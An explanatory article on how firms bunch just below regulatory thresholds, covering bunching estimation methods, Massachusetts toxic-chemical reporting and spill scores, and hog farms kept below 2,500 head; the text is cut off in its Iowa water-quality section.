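# Staying just below regulatory thresholds: emissions cutoffs, synthetic minor permits and AI compute triggers

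## What a threshold does to the firms near it, and how bunching is measured

Many laws apply only to firms above a certain size. Under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, an American factory able to emit 100 tons a year of a common air pollutant counts as a major source and takes on duties that a factory able to emit 99 tons does not have. California's carbon market exempts plants that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year. Some recent laws on artificial intelligence place duties on a developer once training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The quantity at which a legal duty begins is a threshold, and some firms arrange to stay just under it. Economists call the result bunching, which means that there are more firms just below a threshold than there would be without it.

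Much of what firms do to stay below thresholds is lawful. A firm can legally cut its pollution to avoid needing a permit, or build two small plants instead of one large one, unless the rule counts the two together. A firm that emits 140 tons and reports 95 has broken the rules. All three firms appear just below the threshold on a chart of reported sizes, which causes most of the difficulty in studying thresholds.

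### Why rules have cutoffs

Exempting small firms saves the regulator the cost of monitoring them. In *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, a study of California's carbon market, Oumarou (2024) notes that exemptions also spare those firms an expense and make it easier to start a business. Between 2008 and 2021, about four firms in ten emitted less than the 25,000-tonne threshold, and together they accounted for 1.12 percent of emissions. Including them would have raised the number of regulated firms by two-thirds to cover that last 1 percent. But the share of firms below the threshold jumped by more than ten percentage points in 2012, when the programme began, so the threshold itself may be why some firms were small emitters.

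*Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025), a set of preliminary slides, lists similar cutoffs in Canada, China, the European Union and South Africa. Cutoffs may be based on tons emitted, heat output, the size of a livestock operation or the number of customers a water utility serves. Crossing one tends to bring several duties at once. For a major source of air pollution, the slides list tighter technology standards, more frequent permit renewals, closer enforcement and, in areas with dirty air, the purchase of offsetting reductions from other plants.

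### Notches and kinks

Suppose a regulator charges $20 for each ton above 100. A plant that grows from 100 tons to 101 pays $20, and its costs climb a little faster from there on. Suppose instead that a plant at 101 tons must install monitors, hire a compliance officer and keep a permit current, which together cost $50,000 a year. The 101st ton then adds $50,000 a year to the plant's costs. Economists call the charge a kink and the set of duties a notch. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, a review of this literature, defines a kink as a break in the slope of a person's or firm's choice set, and a notch as a break in its level. Not every paper keeps to these definitions. Oumarou calls the Californian threshold a kink, although in the paper's model the firm incurs the whole cost at the threshold.

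Whether a threshold is a notch or a kink affects how strongly people react to it. Pakistan's income tax used to apply each bracket's rate to a person's whole income, so one extra rupee could raise the bill by a large sum, and people just above a bracket line could take home more by earning less. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, examined the records of every income tax filer in the country from 2006 to 2008. Among the self-employed, they found bunching below every notch and missing taxpayers above it. A 2008 reform then let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks instead of notches. The bunching at the old lines vanished, and the new kinks produced at most a small amount that could not be distinguished from chance.

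### When shrinking pays

A firm that would choose a size d units above the threshold if there were no rule loses some profit by shrinking to the threshold. Profit is nearly flat around its peak, so the first unit given up costs almost nothing and each further unit costs more than the one before. A simple formula with that shape puts the yearly loss at (k/2)d², where k measures how steeply profit falls away from the peak. If regulation costs a fixed amount F a year, the firm shrinks when (k/2)d² is less than F, or equivalently when d is less than √(2F/k).

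In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is 100 tons a year, k is $100 a year per ton squared, and F is $50,000 a year.

| Preferred size (tons) | Profit lost by shrinking to 100 | Cost of being regulated | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | $1,250 | $50,000 | shrinks |
| 120 | $20,000 | $50,000 | shrinks |
| 130 | $45,000 | $50,000 | shrinks |
| 131.6 | about $50,000 | $50,000 | indifferent |
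| 140 | $80,000 | $50,000 | stays at 140 |

Every firm that would otherwise have chosen a size between 100 and 131.6 tons ends up at 100. If the industry had two such firms for every ton of size, 63 firms would move to 100 tons, and a chart of firm sizes would show a spike there followed by a gap up to 131.6. The average firm in the spike gives up about $16,700 of profit to save $50,000.

The empty stretch widens only with the square root of F, so doubling F moves the limit from 131.6 tons to 144.7. A lower k also widens it. A plant that can cheaply change fuel or drop a night shift has a low k, and will cut its emissions from further above the threshold to get under it. Charging by the ton raises the limit too. In Oumarou's model, a firm above the threshold pays a fixed compliance cost plus a carbon price on all its emissions, including those below the threshold. Adding a price of $100 a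 ton to the invented example would raise the limit from 131.6 tons to about 135.6.

In real data, some firms stay in the range that should be empty because they never notice the rule or find the change too much trouble. Others cannot hit a target exactly, so the spike spreads into a hump. Both effects appear when Ozaltun and colleagues add random noise to a model of this type. Inertia was widespread in the Pakistani data. Among people in the ranges where earning less would have left them with more money, about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed stayed where they were.

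### Counting the extra firms

To measure bunching a researcher needs the counterfactual distribution, the spread of firm sizes had there been no threshold. Nobody observes it. The usual method, which Kleven and Waseem adapted from earlier work on kinks, builds it from the firms that the rule left alone:

1. Sort the firms into narrow bins by size and count each bin.
2. Mark off a range around the threshold where the rule has distorted the counts.
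3. Fit a smooth polynomial curve to the bins outside that range, and carry the curve across it.
4. Subtract. The surplus over the curve just below the threshold is the excess mass, and the shortfall just above it is the missing mass.

The lower edge of the marked-off range is usually easy to see, but the upper edge is much harder. *Buenas Notches*, an article in the *eJournal of Tax Research*, describes how Kleven and Waseem set the upper edge. Without frictions, every taxpayer missing above the threshold should appear below it, so they chose the edge that makes the missing mass above equal the excess mass below.

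Bunching estimates depend on the fitted curve, which assumes that the distribution would be smooth through the threshold without the rule, and that firms outside the marked-off range behave as they would have without it. The second assumption was plausible for Pakistan's notches, because they hardly changed the tax on a further rupee for people well above the line. It may be less plausible for environmental thresholds. If large plants face tighter standards on every ton, the plants at 150 or 200 tons have shrunk too, and a curve fitted to them will be distorted. Plants that close or never open cause a related problem, since they are missing above the line and do not reappear below it. An alternative is to use the distribution from before the rule, as Oumarou does by comparing 2013 with 2011, but this replaces the smoothness assumption with the assumption that nothing else changed firm sizes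 in between.

In the example, 63 extra firms at two firms per ton imply that the last firm to shrink came down by 31.6 tons. The formula then gives only the ratio F/k, which is 500. A $50,000 burden on firms with k at $100 produces the same spike as a $5,000 burden on firms with k at $10. Estimating a compliance cost from a bunching chart therefore requires a value of k from another source or an assumed model of the firm.

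*Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) shows that the size of a spike depends both on how strongly people respond and on how many of them would have been near the line anyway, which is unobserved. A notch leaves an empty stretch that supplies the missing information, but a kink does not, so any strength of response can fit the data under some unseen distribution. Estimates at a kink therefore vary considerably with the assumption chosen. For married, self-employed Americans at a kink in a federal tax credit, the common method put the responsiveness of reported income at 0.77, one of the paper's alternatives gave 0.55, and a third approach gave a lower bound of 0.48.

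The advantage of notches depends on a visible gap, and frictions fill that gap in. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, object that researchers commonly treat spread-out bunching as if it all sat exactly at the threshold, and leave the cause of the spread out of the model. For taxes, Kleven and Waseem got around the problem of frictions by looking at the range where more work brings less money. Nobody gains by staying there, so the share of people who do shows how common inertia is. Pollution thresholds don't allow as clean a test, because a plant at 105 tons may be inattentive, or its k may be above $4,000, which would make staying there profitable.

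### Testing for a jump

A simpler question is whether the distribution breaks at the threshold. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, gives the example of a doctor who plans to give a drug to the patients in waiting room A and a placebo to those in room B. If the patients hear of the plan, many will move to room A, and a researcher who saw nobody move can still detect it by counting the patients in each room. McCrary's test draws a fine histogram in which no bin straddles the threshold. It then smooths the histogram separately on each side, giving most weight to the bins nearest the threshold, and subtracts the logarithm of the height just below the threshold from the logarithm of the height just above it. With eight firms per ton just below and four just above, the result is −0.69. A value near zero means no break.

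Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, start instead from the running total, the share of firms at or below each size. Its slope is the density, so they fit a smooth curve to it on each side of the threshold and compare the slopes there. The researcher has to choose only the width of the window around the threshold, whereas McCrary's version also requires a bin width.

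Both tests assume that the density would be continuous without the rule, and they work best if everyone who adjusts moves in the same direction. McCrary gives the example of teachers who push some pupils just below the pass mark on an exam, so that they get summer school, and lift an equal number of others just above it. The density then shows no break despite heavy manipulation. This is a small worry for pollution rules, because few plants want to be regulated. Whole-number quantities such as head of livestock are a larger one, because the standard versions of the tests treat size as continuous. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity*, point to a variant by Frandsen for that case. The tests also detect only a break at the threshold itself. If firms keep a safety margin and settle at 85 or 90 tons, the break at 100 tons can be faint even though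 many firms have moved.

Bunching also undermines attempts to learn what a regulation does by comparing firms just below the threshold with firms just above it. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, requires the two groups to be alike apart from the rule. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) explains that the design's assumptions fail when agents fully control the measured quantity, and that researchers then turn to bunching methods. McCrary gives the example of the American civil rights law that covers employers with 15 or more workers. An employer who wants to discriminate and would otherwise hire 16 workers can stop at 14, so the firms with 14 workers include some that stayed small so they could discriminate.

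### Four ways to end up below the line

Even a sharp spike has several possible histories:

- **Real reduction.** An existing plant burns less fuel, makes less, or fits a filter.
- **Entry at a smaller size.** A new plant goes up with a capacity under the line. Nobody shrinks, and the larger plant that would have existed never appears in any record. In California the clustering in 2013 disappeared when Oumarou left out firms that had arrived since 2011.
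- **Splitting or substituting.** The activity moves to a second site, another chemical or the next accounting year. Pakistan taxed people more heavily once self-employment income passed half of their total, and the records show taxpayers crowding just under half.
- **Adjusting the measurement.** The firm changes the number and leaves the activity alone. This can be lawful, as when a rule allows several methods of estimating emissions and the firm picks the lowest, or it can be a false report.

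A firm that gets below a threshold through real reductions may greatly reduce the harm the rule was meant to limit, while one that only adjusts its measurements may not reduce it at all. *Buenas Notches* cites the economist Joel Slemrod's proposed hierarchy of responses to taxes, in which people most readily change the timing of transactions, then their accounting, and last their real activity, such as work and saving. If firms respond to environmental rules in a similar way, the easier responses will make up a good part of many spikes just below thresholds, though this is a guess based on taxes.

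A spike may also have little to do with the rule. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found heavy clustering at round figures in administrative wage records, which people rounding their survey answers could not have caused. Legal thresholds are nearly always round numbers too. Researchers can check for this effect by looking for spikes at the same number before the law took effect, or at other round numbers where the rule does not apply now. The Clean Air Act allows such comparisons because its threshold is 100 tons in most places but 25 or 10 in some heavily polluted ones, and Ozaltun and colleagues plot the three groups separately.

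To tell the four responses apart, researchers need a second measurement that firms had less reason or less ability to adjust. Kleven and Waseem compared the income that wage earners declared with the wages their employers reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. Ozaltun and colleagues compared the emissions a plant's permit allows with the emissions recorded in state inventories, because the permitted figure is, in their words, "hard, not impossible to manipulate strategically".

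A threshold can prompt real reductions that cost more than they are worth. The American tax on cars with high fuel consumption has a notch at every half mile per gallon below 22.4, so a manufacturer whose model is 0.1 miles per gallon short of the next notch can save as much as $1,700 a car by reaching it, while a model 0.4 short gives its manufacturer little reason to improve it. *Buenas Notches* reports a study by Sallee and Slemrod of such notches in the United States and Canada. They put the average reward at $4,720 per mile per gallon, against an environmental benefit of about $800. After subtracting the cost of the improvements, they found a net loss five times as large as the gain that a smooth incentive would have produced.

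## Toxic chemicals in Massachusetts: reports that stop at the threshold

Under most rules with a threshold, regulators lose track of the firms below it, because those firms no longer have to report anything. Massachusetts kept better records for toxic chemicals. The state requires factories to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, and it invites factories that stop reporting a chemical to explain why on the reporting form. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used both kinds of information to estimate how much pollution might have disappeared from the public record while factories were still releasing it. She had presented the study four years earlier under the name Lori Snyder, and the fullest account of it is in *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), a volume of workshop papers from the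 US Environmental Protection Agency.

### How the federal rule works

Massachusetts built its programme on a federal one, the Toxics Release Inventory. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked 40 tonnes of poisonous gas and killed an estimated 2,000 people. Soon afterwards a leak in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that requires industrial plants to disclose their releases of toxic chemicals every year but not to reduce them. EPA publishes the results.

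A plant works through three tests, which appear in EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025):

1. **Industry.** The plant must belong to a covered sector or to the federal government. The original rule, EPA (1988), covered only manufacturing. Mines, many power stations, chemical wholesalers and hazardous waste sites came later.
2. **Staff.** The plant must have at least 10 full-time employees or the equivalent.
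3. **Quantity.** In the calendar year, the plant must have made or imported more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way, for example as a cleaning solvent.

The quantity test applies separately to each of the 800 or so listed chemicals. A plant that meets all three tests for a chemical files a form for it by the following July. Because the three quantities do not add together, a plant could make 24,000 pounds of a chemical, process another 24,000 and clean its machines with 9,000 without filing a form for it. Congress wrote these thresholds into the law and let EPA change them, as EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006) explains. EPA has cut them to 10 or 100 pounds for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things.

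Whether a plant must report a chemical depends on how much it handles, but the public sees how much it releases. In a hypothetical example, a plant uses 10,400 pounds of solvent in one year and reports the 3,000 pounds that evaporate. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, of which about 2,860 evaporate, but it falls below the threshold and files no form. Anyone adding up the plant's releases from the inventory will count zero for that year, although releases fell by only about 5 percent.

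Bennear calls this truncation bias, meaning that totals and rankings are wrong because the record leaves out amounts below the threshold. It can occur without any intent to avoid reporting, since the solvent disappears from the record whether the plant lost a customer or its manager cut the order to avoid filing the form.

Managers do have a motive to get below the threshold, though, because advocacy groups use the inventory to list the worst polluters, and a plant that gets below the threshold drops off the list. At the 2004 workshop Elizabeth David, a consultant, described interviews with 100 Wisconsin firms in the 1990s. The firms' main reason for cutting pollution was to comply with the law, and their second was their ranking in the inventory. A plant above the threshold that fails to file breaks the law, and EPA has taken more than 3,500 enforcement actions connected with the inventory.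 Bennear's study, however, is about plants that no longer had to file.

### Why plants stopped reporting

Under the state's Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, a plant that passes the federal threshold for any one chemical must report each listed chemical that it makes, processes or uses in a combined amount of more than 10,000 pounds. The state's list is also longer than the federal one.

Between 1990 and 1999, 1,092 plants filed 23,200 chemical reports. In 3,758 cases a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next. Plants can choose whether to explain why they stopped reporting a chemical, and they did so in about a third of those cases.

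| Reason the plant gave | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still uses the chemical, but less than the threshold | 844 | 66% |
| Did not use it this year | 96 | 8% |
| Switched to another chemical | 87 | 7% |
| Eliminated it without a substitute | 60 | 5% |
| Decline in business | 31 | 2% |
| Other, most often that the state had taken it off the list | 153 | 12% |

Bennear predicted the missing answers from the ones she had. Her model estimated the chance that a plant had fallen below the threshold while still using the chemical, based on its industry, the year, its past releases and how far above 10,000 pounds its use had been. She counted a plant as still using the chemical if the estimate was over 50 percent, which happened in 72 percent of the unanswered cases. Plants that left the question blank had reported about the same average releases as those that answered it, but the two groups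 differed somewhat in their industries and in the years when they stopped reporting.

In the model, plants closest to the threshold were the most likely to have fallen below it. Random changes in a plant's chemical use would also be more likely to take it below a nearby threshold, which weakens the evidence for deliberate avoidance.

### How much pollution could be missing

Nobody records what a plant releases after it stops reporting, so Bennear calculated the state's total releases on three assumptions about the plants that had slipped below the threshold:

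- They release nothing. Anyone who adds up the reported figures makes this assumption without saying so.
- They go on releasing the last amount they reported, every year, for good. This is the worst case.
- Their releases shrink at the average rate for plants that kept reporting, which was 5 percent a year for all releases and 20 percent a year for releases on the plant's own site.

The worst case has some support. In 287 instances a plant dropped below the threshold and later came back, and its releases averaged 796 pounds more when it returned than when it left. But she points out that a plant that hovers around the threshold may behave differently from one that leaves for good.

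| Fall in releases, 1991 to 1999 | Missing releases are zero | Middle assumption | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases, including waste sent elsewhere | 53.9% | 36.4% | 30.9% |
| Releases on the plant's own site | 70.9% | 64.6% | 37.6% |

Total reported releases fell by 54 percent, and in the worst case 23 of those percentage points came from plants that stopped reporting. The study's best-known result, that up to 40 percent of the reported decline may be artificial, comes from this estimate. Under the middle assumption, these plants account for about a third of the decline in total releases but only about 9 percent of the decline in on-site releases. On-site releases fell by more than a third even in the worst case, so there was a real improvement.

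The result depends on the starting year, because reported off-site releases rose between 1990 and 1991. If the comparison starts in 1990, the reported total fell by 36.7 percent and the worst-case total by 0.6 percent, which would make nearly the whole decline artificial. The result also depends on the predicted answers for plants that skipped the question. When Bennear counted only the plants that said they were below the threshold, the largest share of the decline that could be artificial dropped to 15 percent for all releases and 17 percent for on-site releases. Those figures are probably too low, since they assume that every plant that skipped the question stopped reporting for some other reason.

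Bennear also sorted the plants into four groups each year by their reported releases, as a regulator might grade them from excellent to poor, then sorted them again with the worst-case missing releases added. In the second sorting, 66 percent of the plants first graded excellent moved to a lower group, and only 24 percent of those first graded poor moved to a higher one. A plant can get a good grade by leaving chemicals out of its reports, but it is hard to get a bad one without large reported releases. If only the plants that answered the question count as missing, the figures fall to 33 percent and 7 percent.

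Her headline figure is that up to 45 percent of rankings may be wrong. But in the counts printed in EPA's 2004 volume, 2,950 of 6,590 rankings (45 percent) stayed in the same group, so 55 percent changed. The abstract of the 2008 article still gives 45 percent as the share in error. Either number is an upper limit on that share.

All of these figures are worst-case bounds for one state, not estimates of bunching. Bennear did not compare the number of plants just below 10,000 pounds with a counterfactual distribution, because plants below the threshold do not report their use. Her study therefore shows how much pollution could be missing from the record, but not how many plants went below the threshold to avoid reporting it.

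Tom Beierle of Resources for the Future raised a different objection at the workshop. The Massachusetts programme was meant to reduce the use of toxic chemicals, so a plant that used less was doing what the state had asked. Using less also means fewer accidents and fewer dangerous loads on the roads. Beierle wondered whether some plants picked the answer that showed a decline because they knew the state wanted one. If he is right, many of the exits were real reductions in chemical use, but they would still mislead anyone using the inventory to track releases.

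### The national inventory

*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on the research project that included Bennear's study, suggested that plants' responses to thresholds may distort disclosure data more widely, because many programmes have similar cutoffs. Bennear was more careful, calling any precise extrapolation to the whole country "shaky, at best, and outright misleading at worst".

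The bias could be larger or smaller nationally. Federal thresholds are higher and count each type of use separately, so they leave more out. But Massachusetts plants are smaller, with average reported releases of 22,971 pounds against 166,368 pounds for plants elsewhere, so more of them are probably near the threshold. National totals also depend heavily on a few very large plants. Kraft, Abel and Stephan, in the same workshop volume, cite a count in which 50 of the 21,000 reporting plants produced 31 percent of all releases in 1999. Plants that large are unlikely to fall below 25,000 pounds, so the national total is probably more reliable than a ranking of small plants.

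The best national evidence comes from lead. In 2001 EPA cut the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds. The number of plants reporting it rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and reported releases from 374 million pounds to 443 million. Plants that had not reported lead the year before accounted for 33.5 million pounds of the new total. The old thresholds had left out about three-quarters of the plants but only about 8 percent of the releases. This suggests that the missing plants mattered much more for mapping lead pollution than for estimating the national total. The figures don't measure avoidance, because many of those plants had presumably always used little lead.

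No later test of avoidance in the federal inventory has come to light as of 2026, though one may exist. Such a test is difficult because the federal programme doesn't require plants to disclose how much of a chemical they use, or ask why they stopped reporting it. Bennear proposed adding that question to the form. John Dombrowski, who helped to run the inventory at EPA, told the workshop that this was "not going to happen", and that the agency was considering higher thresholds to reduce paperwork.

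Dombrowski suggested looking at plants that stopped reporting a chemical, then had to resume when EPA lowered the threshold for it. Comparing their releases before and after the gap would show whether the pollution had gone away in the meantime, and would need no new reporting form. EPA warns in its current guidance that plants may meet the reporting criteria in some years and not in others, which can affect trends, but it does not estimate by how much.

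Analysts can partly guard against this problem. Bennear recommends checking whether a policy reduced the number of chemicals that plants report, as well as the pounds. If only the pounds fell, the improvement is probably real. Analysts can also repeat the analysis using only plants that reported the same chemicals throughout.

### Spill scores just below 350

Massachusetts also has a programme with data on both sides of the threshold, so researchers can measure the bunching directly. Anyone responsible for an oil or chemical spill there must hire a licensed private contractor to judge how serious it is. The state privatised this work in 1993, after its own staff had fallen far behind. Until 2014 the contractor filled in a scoresheet, with points for how people might be exposed, the amount and toxicity of the spill, and the people, water supplies and wildlife nearby.

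Scores could range from 18 to 1,320. A site that scored 350 or more went into Tier I, where the state supervised it more closely and the permit cost more. A lower score usually put it in Tier II, with less scrutiny and fewer public meetings. The contractor who scored the site often also cleaned it up for a fixed price, and so kept any savings from a Tier II classification.

Marion and West (2024), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, collected the scores of 11,347 sites. McCrary's test for a break gave −1.14 at 350, so scores were about three times as dense just below the threshold as just above it. Using a counterfactual distribution, they estimated that contractors had marked down about 40 percent of the sites whose true scores lay between 350 and 399, with a standard error of just under 3 percentage points. The marked-down sites made up 2.65 percent of all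 sites, or about 300, and most ended up between 325 and 349. With accurate scores, Tier I would have had over 20 percent more sites.

Of the four ways to end up below a threshold, this looks most like adjusting the measurement. Contractors score a spill after it has happened, so nobody can have planned a smaller one. An owner might lower the score honestly by removing some of the oil before the assessment, which could take place up to a year later. But the scoresheet also let the contractor add or subtract up to 50 points for unusual conditions at the site. Contractors subtracted points at only 5.4 percent of all sites, but at nearly a quarter of those with final scores between 330 and 349. None of the 90 sites that scored between 350 and 359 had a deduction.

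Setting that item to zero everywhere would have put 13 percent more sites in Tier I, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the marked-down scores. The rest must come from other parts of the scoresheet, but Marion and West do not try to say which. They also can't show that any particular deduction was false, because the rules let contractors use their judgment, and a contractor might reasonably have thought the formula exaggerated the danger at a particular site. But contractors who were only correcting a crude formula would sometimes have raised a site's score above the threshold, and nearly all the changes were downward. Marion and West compare this with research on industrial plants in India, where private auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. When a field experiment there gave auditors reasons to tell the truth, both false readings and pollution fell.

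The scores affected how well sites were cleaned up. Sites scoring just above 350 were 31 percentage points more likely than those just below to reach the state's highest standard, at which the remaining contamination poses no significant risk. They were 20 points less likely to end with limits on how people may use the land, which allow some contamination to stay in the ground. Contractors may have been most eager to lower the scores of sites whose owners wanted a cheap cleanup, which could explain part of the gap.

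Contractors also marked down sites more often in poorer neighbourhoods. Where incomes were below the median, they marked down 54 percent of the sites in the range where they could plausibly do so, against 28 percent in richer neighbourhoods. The gaps by race and education were about as large. Marion and West suggest that owners may gain less from a thorough cleanup where property is cheap, and that contractors may expect fewer questions from the neighbours. Because income, race, education and house prices go together, the data can't show which matters most.

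In April 2014 the state replaced the scoresheet with a short list of yes-or-no questions, any one of which could put a site in Tier I. Tier I's share of sites had averaged 14 percent between 1995 and 2005 and had fallen to 5.9 percent by 2011. It was 11.2 percent in the year before the change. Afterwards it rose substantially, and the differences in income and race between Tier I and Tier II neighbourhoods narrowed. The responsible party still hires and pays the contractor, but there is no longer a total score that could be lowered to 349 to keep a site out of Tier I.

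## Hog farms below 2,500 head: avoidance that cancelled the benefit of the rule

Hog farmers near a federal threshold mostly decide whether to stay below it when they choose how many barns to build, unlike the Massachusetts contractors, who lowered scores after a spill. A farm that keeps at least 2,500 hogs weighing 55 pounds or more comes under the strictest livestock rules of the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, while a farm with 2,499 usually does not. Economists have measured how farmers responded after the government tightened those rules in 2003, and whether nearby streams got cleaner.

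### What the 2,500th hog brings

American farms that confine livestock produce about 500 million tons of manure a year, roughly three times as much waste as the country's people produce. Farmers store it in pits or lagoons and spread it on fields as fertiliser. Manure gets into streams when a lagoon leaks or overflows, or when rain washes it off fields that have received more than the crops can absorb. The Clean Water Act bars large livestock operations, like factories with waste pipes, from discharging into rivers without a permit. The detailed rules date from the 1970s, and EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Permit Regulation and Effluent Limitation Guidelines* (2003) tightened them but kept the old size classes.

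| Hogs of 55 pounds or more | Does the farm come under the rule? |
|---|---|
| 2,500 or more | Yes |
| 750 to 2,499 | Only if waste reaches a stream through a ditch, pipe or similar device, if a stream runs through the site, or if regulators inspect the farm and designate it as a significant polluter |
| Under 750 | Only if regulators inspect the farm and designate it |

The 2003 rule gave a farm in the top class several duties at once, which makes the threshold a notch:

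- It had to apply for a permit, or show that it had no potential to discharge.
- It had to write and follow a nutrient management plan, which limits the manure on each field to what the crops there can use.
- It had to store its manure and dirty water so that nothing escaped except in extreme rain. The benchmark for an existing farm was the heaviest day of rain expected once in 25 years.
- It had to keep records and report every year.

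New hog farms faced a stricter standard than existing ones. They could not discharge anything, but EPA considered a farm compliant if its storage was big enough for a once-in-100-years storm.

EPA justified the threshold on the grounds that a small share of farms produces most of the manure. It expected the rule to cover 15,500 of the country's 238,000 confined livestock operations, about 6.5 percent, which produced close to 60 percent of the manure. It had considered a lower threshold, equivalent to 1,250 hogs. Many farmers and others objected that this would drive small operations out of business, while some commenters wanted the threshold lower still. EPA decided that a low threshold would burden farmers and regulators even in places without a pollution problem, and it left most smaller farms to voluntary programmes.

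In 2005 a federal appeals court struck down part of the rule, holding that EPA could not make a farm apply for a permit merely because it might discharge. Under the revision described in EPA's *Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations Final Rulemaking* (2008), only farms that discharged or proposed to discharge had to apply. But the revision also required farms seeking permits to submit their manure plans for public comment, made those plans enforceable, and removed new hog farms' option of building for the 100-year storm. In 2011 another court struck down part of the revised duty to apply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Animal Waste and Water Quality* (2016), and EPA changed the rule again in 2012.

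Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Concentrated animal feeding operations*, as in force in July 2026, a farm needs a permit only if it discharges. The 2,500-hog threshold still affects farms without a permit. When rain washes manure off the fields of a farm at or above the threshold, it counts as exempt farm runoff only if the farm has followed proper manure practices, and the farm must keep records to show that it has.

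Permits are now scarce in some of the main livestock states. EPA's *NPDES CAFO Permitting Status Report* (2025) lists 3,938 concentrated animal feeding operations in Iowa, across all kinds of livestock, but only 162 discharge permits. In Kansas, all 429 operations have permits. A farm that never discharges can lawfully go without a permit, so the Iowa figure does not prove that anyone is breaking the law. But the figures suggest that the consequences of crossing the threshold differ from state to state.

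### Where farmers stopped

Sneeringer and Key, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, looked for bunching at 2,500 hogs in the Census of Agriculture for 2002, just before the new rule, and for 2007, four years after it. They studied only farms that fatten pigs to market weight, so that the farms were comparable. They published the full study as *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011) and a summary as *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff* (2012).

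Hog farms were getting bigger throughout the period. By 2007 there were fewer farms with under 1,700 head and more with over 3,500, as expected in an industry where large farms have lower costs per animal. That growth alone should have left the distribution of farm sizes smooth at 2,500 head, as it was in 2002, but by 2007 the distribution had a sharp break there.

The threshold was the same in both years, but the old rule probably had little force, which would explain the 2002 result. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covered about 12,800 operations, only 4,000 of which had permits. Some large farms also claimed they needed no permit because they would discharge only in a severe storm. Farmers who could cross the threshold without much consequence had little reason to stay below it.

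Sneeringer and Key estimate that about 8 percent of the farms near the threshold that might have come under the rule avoided it by staying just below. *Going Half Hog* (Chicago Policy Review, 2012), which describes the same study, reports the figure as 7.7 percent of the farms that would otherwise have kept between 2,500 and 5,000 hogs.

Avoidance reached 23 percent in some states but was under 3 percent in Nebraska and Wisconsin. States interpret and enforce the federal rules themselves, and some add their own, which may account for much of the difference. As Chicago Policy Review points out, Sneeringer and Key could not attribute the avoidance to any particular regulation. The timing fits the 2003 federal rule, but state requirements introduced at 2,500 hogs between the two censuses would have produced the same break.

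The break probably reflects real herd sizes more than false reports. The Department of Agriculture, which runs the census, does not enforce the Clean Water Act, so farmers had little to gain by understating their herds. Keeping 2,400 hogs to avoid the rule is also legal. The rule limits herd splitting by counting two operations with the same owner as one if they adjoin or share a waste disposal system. But two 2,400-hog barns on separate sites with separate lagoons count as two mid-sized farms, even though together they would produce about as much manure as a single 4,800-hog farm that had to follow a plan.

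Farmers who stay small give up some profit. Chicago Policy Review cites a forecast of $17 profit per hog for 2012. At that rate, a farmer who raised two groups of pigs a year and stopped 500 short of the preferred herd would lose about $17,000 a year, plus whatever the larger farm would have saved on its other animals. If complying with the rule cost noticeably more than this total, the farmer would do better to stop at 2,499. The estimate is rough because profits vary widely around the industry average and many farmers raise pigs under contract to a meat packer.

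### Why new farms avoided the rule more

Most of the avoidance came from new farms that opened just under the threshold, and less came from existing farms that shrank or stopped growing. The avoidance rate among new entrants in 2007 was 10.5 percent. The overall rate of 7.7 percent includes those entrants, so the rate among established farms must have been lower.

One reason is the cost of changing size. A farmer who already has barns for 3,000 hogs must leave some of that space empty to get under the threshold and still pay for all of it, while someone planning a new farm can order smaller barns.

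The rule itself probably widened the difference, though this is an inference from the legal deadlines that Sneeringer and Key did not test. New large hog farms had to meet the stricter storage standard and have a manure plan ready when they opened. Existing farms originally had until the end of 2006 to write a plan, and after the court case EPA extended the deadline to February 2009. Many established farms above 2,500 hogs had therefore not yet faced the full cost of the rule at the time of the 2007 census.

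Both differences raise √(2F/k), which is how far above the threshold a farm's ideal size can be before staying below it stops being worthwhile. Suppose a new farm faces twice the regulatory cost (F) of an existing one, and its penalty for being the wrong size (k) is a quarter as large. The new farm would then stay below the threshold even if its ideal size were almost three times as far above it. These ratios are invented, and the measured gap between new and existing farms is smaller than they might suggest, but they show how the two effects multiply.

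A researcher who followed only the farms that existed in 2002 would see few of them shrink and might conclude that the threshold hardly mattered, missing the new farms that opened below it. The threshold's effect on the industry can also grow over time, as old farms close and new ones open with the threshold in mind. The 2007 census was too early to show how far this went, and it came before the 2008 revision removed part of the reason to stay small.

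### What happened to Iowa's streams

Iowa raises about a third of American hogs, and researchers there could check whether the rule did what EPA had promised. Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025), in *Size-based regulation and water quality*, matched the regulatory records of individual livestock farms to downstream pollution monitors. The study covers 2000 to 2012, several years on each side of the 2003 rule, according to Ohio State University's press release *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025).

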